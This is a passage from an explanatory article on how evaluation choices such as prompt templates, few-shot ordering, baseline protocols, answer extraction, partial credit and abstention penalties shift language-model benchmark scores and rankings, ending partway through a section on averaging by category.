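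The losses were uneven enough to reverse rankings. On SST-2, Gemma-3-4B beat Llama-3.2-3B 92.3% to 84.2% when the instruction was next to the text, but lost 48.8% to 62.0% when it wasn't. A table combining scores from teams that used different templates could show Gemma 30 points ahead or 35 points behind.

Gemma's 48.8% is about what guessing would achieve on a test with two possible answers, and Mistral-7B fell further, to 43.4%, so the models were probably often failing to give a usable label. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a lone sentence, separated from its instruction, as text to continue rather than classify, but they didn't test this. The position of the instruction also may not account for the whole drop, because the scores for instructions next to the text are averages over three prompts, one of which includes worked examples.

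Across ten models, size did not reliably predict how sensitive a model was. The largest swing, 91.6 points on SST-2, was in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's finding about modern reasoning models may therefore not apply to small ones or to tests that expect only a label.

### Worked examples

Even the order of few-shot examples can affect a score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only their order. The model scored 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8% with the five orders he tried. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the spread. The lowest score came from the examples' original order, the one an evaluator would most likely use.

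Order can matter because a model predicts each token from everything before it, so rearranging the examples changes the input. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite earlier research showing that worked examples can bias a model towards particular outputs. If the last few examples all have the answer C, the model may lean towards C. Verma didn't investigate what caused the 34-point range in his results. Five examples have 120 possible orders, so the full range could be wider, though the typical effect could be much smaller. In another of his tests, the larger Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% with no examples and 75.2% with five, which suggests that examples don't always have such a strong effect.

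The choice of example matters too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tried several on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| The first of Qwen's four official examples | 34.6% | 54.0% |
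| All four official examples | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| One algebra problem, with a solution written by the model | 59.0% | 75.4% |

One well-chosen example did better than four official ones. If a results table lists only "four-shot", readers can't tell which examples the evaluator used or in what order.

### The same settings or the best settings

An evaluator can give every model identical settings or find the settings that suit each one. Identical settings are simpler to describe, but they can handicap a model. Models trained to follow instructions are designed for prompts in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins and ends. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that these models did worse without the template, whereas some base models, which have had no such training, may do better with the bare question. They also found that changing the temperature alone could move a model's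 score by up to 15 points on small mathematics benchmarks. They recommend tuning the temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across benchmarks.

One of these approaches measures a model's score under a particular prompt and temperature, and the other measures the best score it can reach with a certain amount of tuning. The best score is closer to what people usually mean by capability, but it is only comparable across models if each gets a similar amount of tuning. The evaluator should also tune on separate questions, because the highest score from twenty prompts tried on the test itself reflects luck as well as prompt quality.

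### Training gains measured from a low baseline

Researchers often measure how much a training method improves a model by subtracting the model's score before training, called the baseline, from its score afterward. Many papers from 2025 did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training increases the probability of the kinds of response that earned a reward.

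Comparing a model's scores from before and after training can be unfair even when both come from the same protocol, as they usually do. The protocol may handicap the untrained model in a way that the training fixes. For example, if a model tends to repeat itself until it hits the output limit, training can teach it to stop, and its score will rise even if it is no better at mathematics.

Hochlehnert and colleagues reran many of these models. The original papers had used output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and from 1 to 64 runs. The new tests used one evaluation harness on one type of rented computer, with ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others. Each model had a suitable chat template and its own tuned temperature. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math models, which can't handle long texts.

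Three models trained from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 show how much the gains shrank on AIME 2024. The originally reported scores come from the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), except for Open-RS, whose scores come from the paper that introduced it, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025).

| Model | Reported: before → after | Gain | Rerun: before → after | Gain |
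|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 28.9% → 43.1% | 14.2 | 28.7% → 37.0% | 8.3 |
| Open-RS (best version) | 28.9% → 46.7% | 17.8 | 28.7% → 31.3% | 2.6 |
| Light-R1-7B | 55.5% → 59.1% | 3.6 | 52.3% → 53.0% | 0.7 |

The baseline scores changed fairly little, and most of the shrinkage came from lower scores for the trained models. Lucky runs may explain part of that drop, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs of one model on these small benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Based on the variation between the ten reruns, DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is probably real. The Open-RS gain of 2.6 points has a standard error of 2.9 and could easily be due to chance.

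Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

### The dispute over Qwen baselines

That 64.3% became important in a dispute over surprising gains from training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers. Wang and colleagues reported similarly large gains from training on a single problem.

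Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers, including these two. They argued that most of the papers reported baselines well below the scores the untrained models get in standard evaluations. They suspected that the causes were poor prompts and answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures and low output limits. The table compares the papers' MATH500 baselines with those that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

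| Training | Reported baseline | Corrected baseline | Trained score | Reported gain | Gain over corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Rewards for answer format only, 7B (same paper) | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers, 7B (same paper) | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
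| One training problem, 1.5B (Wang and colleagues) | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| One training problem, 7B (same paper) | 51.0% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 28.2 | 14.9 |

The last column is itself a mismatched comparison, because it subtracts a baseline measured under one protocol from a trained score measured under another. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' protocol would also have raised the trained models' scores, the real gains are larger than the column shows. Chandak and colleagues relied on published numbers and urged researchers to release their trained models and individual answers, which would let others test the trained and untrained models in the same way. Their corrected figures are also not fully independent of *A Sober Look*, because Prabhu co-wrote both papers. However, two other groups also got about 64% for the untrained 7B model.

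Experiments within each paper avoid this problem, and they support much of the criticism. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH500 score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short "Math Problem" label | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from the training project SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
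| "Lorem ipsum" filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt alone closes 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. Using meaningless Latin filler as the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Shao and colleagues note that other random passages don't always help, so this result shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt and isn't a reason to use filler. Readable answers don't fully explain the scores, because the filler produced fewer of them than Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt did.

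Wang and colleagues checked how much of their own gain came from fixing the format. Better formatting explains much of the gain, but not all of it. The algebra problem that worked so well as an example in the prompt was one of their training problems. Putting it in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 from training on it. For the 1.5B model, the gains were 23.0 and 36.8 points. They also found that about 40% of the untrained 1.5B model's responses and 20% of the untrained 7B model's ended in repetition, compared with 2% for a Llama model. But when they rewarded the 1.5B model only for putting its answer in the right format, it finished about 7 points below the version rewarded for correct answers.

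*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, accepts that different prompts produce different baselines and make absolute scores harder to compare, but replies that the findings hold across prompts. *Spurious Rewards* reports that models trained with three of the prompts ended up with similar scores. This supports the claim that training helps, but not any particular figure for how much. With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, the model started 13.8 points higher than with Qwen's default, so if its final score was about the same, it gained about 14 points less.

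The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Shao and colleagues had argued from the start that this training mostly brings out what a model can already do, and their critics argue that a better prompt can do the same without training. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the headline gains but warn that large gains on Qwen models can appear without genuine improvements in capability. The abstract attributes such gains to a feature of the training algorithm that amplifies existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90% during training. Before training, the 7B model got 60.9% of problems right when it reasoned in code and 28.0% when it didn't. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same random rewards.

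Other researchers have proposed different explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorized answers, so the gains would be partly due to contamination. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. Results on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models, are compatible with both explanations. Shao and colleagues' alternatives to correct-answer rewards changed the 7B model's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, whereas random rewards had raised its AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points.

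## How the answer is extracted from the output

An evaluation harness must determine a model's answer before scoring it. On a multiple-choice test, it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without having the model write anything, or it can let the model write a response and extract the choice from the text. Evaluators publish both kinds of score under the same benchmark name, and the two can differ widely.

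### One question scored both ways

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, illustrate the difference with a question about what a desert environment is like. The correct answer is C, "arid and parched". Option A is "dry and grass covered", and B and D describe lush places.

In option-probability scoring, the prompt contains the question and the options and ends with "Answer:". The harness then looks up the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Suppose the model gives A 30%, C 25%, B and D 1% each, and the remaining 43% to other words, such as "The". The harness ignores the 43% and submits A, the most probable of the four letters. These percentages are invented, but in the paper's example this method did choose A, which is wrong. The paper doesn't explain why, but some of A's probability may have belonged to the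 ordinary word "a" at the start of a sentence, since the model's written response begins "A desert environment".

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a response and the answer is then extracted from it. In this example, the model explained that deserts have little rain and finished with "The most probable answer may be C." A human reader can see that the model chose C, but a pattern-matching rule didn't recognise the wording and found no answer. When the prompt required a fixed format instead, the model replied "Answer: D." Every method extracted D correctly, but D was the wrong answer.

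Option-probability scoring takes little compute and always yields an answer. But it doesn't work for models that reason in writing before choosing, and many companies don't give outsiders access to their models' probabilities. Generated-answer scoring works for any model, but its scores depend on the extractor.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by the company that ran the ranking, traces the discrepancy to the software. Three widely used programs all ran MMLU, but they compared different things:

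| Implementation | What the software compares | When the model gets the point |
|---|---|---|
| Original (University of California, Berkeley) | The probabilities of the four letters | The right letter is the most probable of the four |
| HELM (Stanford University) | The probabilities of all possible next tokens | The right letter is the most probable token of all |
| Harness (EleutherAI, January 2023 version) | The probabilities of the four full options, each with its letter and text | The right option is the most probable of the four |

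Hugging Face gives the example of a biology question on which a model gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three letters, but gives the word "Zygote" a higher probability than all four. The original implementation gives the model a point and HELM doesn't. The Harness version instead calculates the probability of a whole answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by combining the probabilities of its tokens. Longer options tend to get lower totals unless the software corrects for length.

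The prompts also differed slightly. The Harness version, for example, left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". All three normally put five worked examples before each question.

Hugging Face ran the same models through all three:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
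| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B led the table only under the Harness version, by 3.9 points over LLaMA-65B. Under the original implementation it came third, 7.8 points behind LLaMA-65B. Falcon-7B was last under the original implementation but fifth under the Harness. The original and HELM scores are close, which suggests that after five worked examples the models rarely gave a word like "Zygote" a higher probability than a letter. Scoring the full text of the options made a much bigger difference, lowering the strong models' scores and raising those of models that had been little better than guessing.

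Each column compares the models under one protocol, so neither Falcon's lead nor LLaMA's is a false gap. False gaps come from comparing scores across columns. Someone who retrained LLaMA-65B perfectly, tested it with the Harness version and compared the result with the score in Meta's paper would think their model was about 15 points worse. This mismatch is the source of the 14.9-point difference that *Rollout Cards* describes.

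EleutherAI's contributors changed their code to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Hugging Face did not claim that the original method was the best. Comparing only the four answer letters may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other response.

### How easily multiple-choice rankings change

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, studied the problem more systematically with 11 open models. They compared three kinds of option-probability scoring. Symbol scoring compares the letters, as the original MMLU code does. Cloze scoring never shows the model the list of options, and compares how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question. Hybrid scoring shows all the options but compares their text. These are the MMLU scores of five of the models, without worked examples:

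| Model | Symbol | Hybrid | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 59.5% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.4% | 55.1% | 48.7% |
| Yi-6B | 61.1% | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% |

Yi-6B ranks third of the 11 models with symbol scoring and eighth with cloze scoring. The ranks differ partly because the models' cloze scores are closer together. The best and worst models are 32 points apart with symbol scoring but only 9 with cloze scoring, where a small change in score can therefore move a model several places.

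The usual scoring method also varies by benchmark. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is usually scored with the cloze method. Switching to symbol scoring raised Yi-34B's score from 61.5% to 90.7% but lowered Llama-2-7B's from 46.3% to 42.4%.

Alzahrani and colleagues' headline result is that small changes to a test can move a model up to eight places in the ranking. When they rearranged the options so that the right answer was always B, Llama-2-7B-chat rose from tenth to second. The model tends to pick B, so its score rose from 46.4% to 69.4%. When the right answer was always A, the base model, Llama-2-7B, rose from last place to first.

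No real benchmark puts every right answer in the same place, so these results are better evidence of the models' biases than of how much a leaderboard would change. Shuffling the options at random is more realistic. On the full benchmark, this lowered every model's score by 1.3 to 9.7 points, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. Some of the loss may come from options such as "All of the above", which stop making sense when they move. Other changes hardly mattered, such as removing the subject name or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

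Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring because it reduces the bias towards particular letters, though they acknowledge it isn't fully robust. It also lowered every model's MMLU score, so hybrid scores, like cloze scores, aren't comparable with published symbol scores.

### When the scoring method doesn't suit the model

Option-probability scoring assumes that the next token is where the model would put its answer. The gap of about 56 points that Verma found for Qwen3-14B on MMLU arose because this assumption failed after a chat template. His full test compared four setups on 1,000 questions:

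| Prompt | Scoring method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Generated answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five worked examples | Generated answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Option probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Option probabilities | 21.1% |

The first three scores are within two points of each other, so the two methods can agree. The fourth is below the 25% expected from guessing.

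A score of 21.1% from a capable model is an obvious sign that something is wrong, but an evaluator could easily mistake a smaller loss, such as Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 12.6 points, for a lack of knowledge. Verma didn't isolate why the gap varies so much between models. He suggests that their chat templates, the way they split answer letters into tokens, and their later training may all play a part.

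Newer models have the same problem, and it doesn't always favour the same method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports these results for two 2026 models on RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test:

| Model | Generated answer | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen leads by 40 points with one extraction method, and Gemma leads by 27 with the other. If the low scores mostly come from failures to extract the models' answers, it may be fairest to compare each model's better score, which leaves a gap of 0.7 points. These cases are extreme, and the median difference across the eight models that the choice of method affected was 2.8 points.

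### Different extractors, identical text

Rerunning a model to test a new scoring method usually changes its responses as well. Verma avoided this by having Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K questions once, saving the text, and applying three extractors to it:

| Extractor | Right answers | Score | Why it gave this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% | Found final answers that came after the marker or without one |
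| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% | Missed answers that weren't at the marker |
| Number after phrases such as "the answer is", or after an equals sign at the end | 720 | 54.59% | Often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation |

The 35.8-point gap between the highest and lowest scores comes entirely from the extractor. A strict rule can miss right answers, but a loose one doesn't necessarily give a higher score, because it can pick up a wrong number before it reaches the right one. The last-number rule scored highest here, but it would fail on a response that ended by checking its answer against another number. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. Verma recommends checking an extractor against a sample of hand-labelled responses.

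*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the SecEval benchmark because the official settings requested fewer tokens than the hosting company's minimum. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from error messages in which the extractor happened to find the right letter. With a valid limit, the model scored 81.4%. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the right answer exactly, and 80.0% when only the start had to match. RedSage-Bench reports both metrics without saying which is the main one, so two people could honestly publish different figures for the same model. Here too the typical effect was small, with a median of 1.3 points across the affected models.

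### How well extractors agree with people

To test which methods extract answers correctly, Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 responses from eight models and record which option each response chose, or that it made no valid choice. They compared these labels with the answers from pattern matching, option probabilities and xFinder, a language model that other researchers had trained to extract answers. The table shows the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

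| Prompt | Option probabilities | Pattern matching | xFinder (8 billion parameters) | Human readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | not applicable | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Demands a fixed answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods work reasonably well when the prompt fixes the format. They get worse when the model writes freely, while people remain almost as consistent as before.

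The extraction method can change the conclusion of an experiment. On a corrected version of MMLU, pattern matching gave the eight models an average of 57.7% with a fixed answer format and 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning seemed not to help. When xFinder extracted the answers instead, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. Pattern matching had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoning responses.

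The xFinder scores may be too high, however. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supports one option but whose final answer is another, such as one that places most Venus figurines in Europe and concludes "Africa". xFinder was supposed to mark these as having no valid answer, but the larger version did so for only 1.9% of them. It also sometimes answered the question itself. When responses settled on no option, it still picked one in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording, and was right about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that gives vague responses could therefore get credit for correct answers that the extractor supplied.

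All eight tested models had between one and eight billion parameters. Larger models may state their answers more clearly, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching with a large model's judgments, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. Llama-3-70B did not put its answer in the requested form on more than 60% of open-ended mathematics problems. Pattern matching lowered its score on these tasks by 30.4 points, but lowered the 8B version's by only 5.4.

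### Is following a format part of the capability?

A difference in formatting can look like a difference in quality. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) used their evaluation software, AuditKIT, to test three models on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2. They scored the same responses twice, first comparing the whole response with the correct label, then comparing only the label extracted from it.

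| Model | Whole response | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 91% |

Llama-2-13B scores 35 points below Llama-3.1-8B before extraction and 2 points below it afterwards. None of the remaining differences between the three models is statistically significant. All three models went through the same protocol both times, so checking that the protocols matched would not have revealed the problem.

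Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the same thing in a larger comparison of 36 models. Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3-32B's score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma-3-27B's score did not fall. Qwen's answers were nearly always in the right place, and almost all of its loss came from the next step, when the software compared the extracted text with the answer key. For example, a strict comparison can reject "C. arid and parched" because the key contains only "C".

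For some uses, a model that ignores format instructions is worse and deserves its lower score. If a company feeds a model's output straight into a program that accepts only "positive" or "negative", Llama-2-13B's 58% is a good estimate of how often the system will work. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider following a format an important capability, but argue that it should not affect scores for knowledge or reasoning.

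The reply is much weaker when the score is supposed to measure something else. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none of them aims to test formatting. The reply also fails when the instructions are at fault. One benchmark showed models an answer template containing a placeholder, and four of the ten models copied it, returned mostly empty responses or continued the instructions. All four gave valid responses once the placeholder was removed. Another benchmark's prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the extractor took the last suitable string anywhere in the response, so a model could lose points even if it followed the prompt.

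Even a real formatting mistake may matter little in practice if a few lines of code can fix it. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on linguistics olympiad problems. Its scorer compared answers with the key line by line, so one missing line could misalign all the later ones. Simple clean-up, such as removing extra item labels, raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose output was already clean gained nothing. A model with clean output and a score of 70 would have appeared 9 points ahead of Claude Opus before the clean-up and 5 points behind after it.

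Requiring a strict format can also reduce the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. On the science and mathematics questions in Molfese and colleagues' tests, the models averaged 47.2% when they reasoned step by step and 43.6% when they had to use a fixed format, with xFinder extracting the answers in both cases.

An evaluator who cares about both formatting and content can report them separately. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) does this for models that pull data out of research papers. It first counts badly formatted outputs, then repairs what it can and scores the content. In one setting, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model produced broken output 65% of the time and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model 42% of the time, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 always followed the format. These differences did not track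 answer quality, so a combined score would have hidden which models were good at the task and which were only good at following the format.

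## What counts as correct and how results are averaged

Once the harness has extracted an answer, the evaluator must decide how many points it earns. The evaluator needs rules for scoring partly right answers, refusals and crashed runs, and for combining the points into one number.

### Partial credit

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer earns its point only if every part is right. Partial credit counts each part separately. Suppose every task in a benchmark has ten steps. Model A gets nine steps right on every task. Model B gets all ten right on half the tasks and five right on the others. A leads 90% to 75% with partial credit, but B leads 50% to 0% under all-or-nothing scoring. A is more useful to someone who can fix the one wrong step, and B is more useful to someone who can't.

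All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress and then exaggerate it. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
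| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then shoots up.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. This worried people in AI safety, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps mostly came from the scoring rule.

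Their argument starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law, then for a model with N parameters

loss = (N/c)^α, with c a positive constant and α negative

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

An answer of L tokens counts as an exact match only if every token is right, so

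exact-match score ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

The exponent L turns a gradual rise in p into an apparent jump, and longer answers make the jump sharper. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

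"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed changing, the models improved steadily with size. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. A model that answers correctly once in a thousand tries can easily score zero on a test of 100 questions.

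Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives a point when the right option is the most probable. On a two-option question, the second metric gives no credit as the probability of the right option climbs from 10% to 49%, then a full point at 51%. The 92% figure is weak evidence, since widely used metrics will account for more of the claims anyway. Better evidence comes from rescoring tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh metrics.

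These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but they don't show that metrics produced every observed jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, still changes abruptly under other metrics. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the median step between models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, despite the 70-point jump between the last two models.

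Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens of training. On MMLU, all three sizes scored near the 25% expected from guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Three other benchmarks, covering Chinese exams and mathematics problems in two languages, had almost the same threshold. On MMLU and the Chinese exams, Du and colleagues also found the threshold with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score.

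The result from Du and colleagues is strong evidence that some abilities begin only at a threshold. But the scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve shows more of a bend than a jump. The Brier score had also been improving before the threshold, though Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean the model has become better at the task.

Experiments with small models suggest that some changes really are abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers but had different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Neither result shows how often abrupt changes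 occur in large models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the choice of metric depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so exact match is a reasonable measure of whether a model is a usable calculator. Counting wrong digits is better for predicting when a future model will become one.

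### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Plain accuracy counts an abstention, where a model says it doesn't know the answer, as a wrong answer. Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while Model B answers only 60 of them and gets 50 right.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 0.60 | 0.83 |
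| One point for a right answer, minus one for an error | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| One point for a right answer, minus a third for an error | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A leads by 10 percentage points on plain accuracy but trails by 20 when one point is deducted for each error. With a penalty of λ points per error, A's score is 0.60 − 0.40λ and B's is 0.50 − 0.10λ. They tie when λ is one third, and B leads at any larger penalty.

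The two models might know the same things. Suppose the test has four options per question and both models get the same 50 questions right out of the 60 that B answers. If A guesses at random on the other 40, it will get about 10 more right, which accounts for its lead on plain accuracy. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer cancels the benefit of guessing, because random guesses among four options produce, on average, three wrong answers for every right one.

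The penalty for a wrong answer, λ, also determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Without a penalty, it should always guess. An evaluator who adds a penalty without mentioning it in the prompt therefore measures a model's default caution, which the developer may have tuned for a different rule.

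AA-Omniscience, a factuality benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the one-point penalty. Its main index gives zero points for an abstention and runs from −100 to 100, so A would score 20 and B 40. The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than no answer, while a wrong guess in a brainstorming session does almost no harm.

If accuracy is measured only on the questions a model answers, the model can score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Similarly, leaving out questions that a model refused for safety reasons raises its score if those questions were hard. Counting refusals as errors avoids this, but then a low score may reflect caution rather than ignorance.

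### Crashes, timeouts and missing tasks

Sometimes an answer is missing because the software failed. If a model would get 80% of the questions right but one request in ten crashes at random, it scores 72% when crashes count as errors and about 80% when the evaluator reruns or ignores them.

Epoch AI handles failed requests differently depending on what it is testing. When it compared companies that host open models, it allowed up to three retries and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which makes sense for a test of the hosts. For the model scores on its public benchmarking hub, it normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a result. Ignoring failed requests is safe only if the failures are unrelated to question difficulty. Timeouts are often related to it, because models tend to write longer responses to harder questions.

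Whole tasks can go missing too, like the 23 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI left out when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Nobody can tell from the percentages how the models would have done on them, but it is easy to work out the limits. If a model's score on the other 477 problems is s, then its score on all 500 lies between

0.954 × s, if it would have failed all 23, and

0.954 × s + 4.6 points, if it would have solved them all.

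A model that solved 334 of the 477 problems (70.0%) would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set of 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Another model that scored 71% on all 500 could be anywhere from 4.2 points ahead to 0.4 points behind.

Both extremes are unlikely. If the model would have solved 40% of the missing problems instead of 70%, its full score would be 1.4 points lower. So the omission matters little when one model leads by 10 points, but it can determine which model is ahead when the lead is 2 points. It doesn't affect a comparison between o3 and o4-mini if both ran on the same 477 problems.

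### Averaging by question or by category

Most benchmarks have more questions in some categories than in others. Suppose that a test has 900 coding questions and 100 law questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
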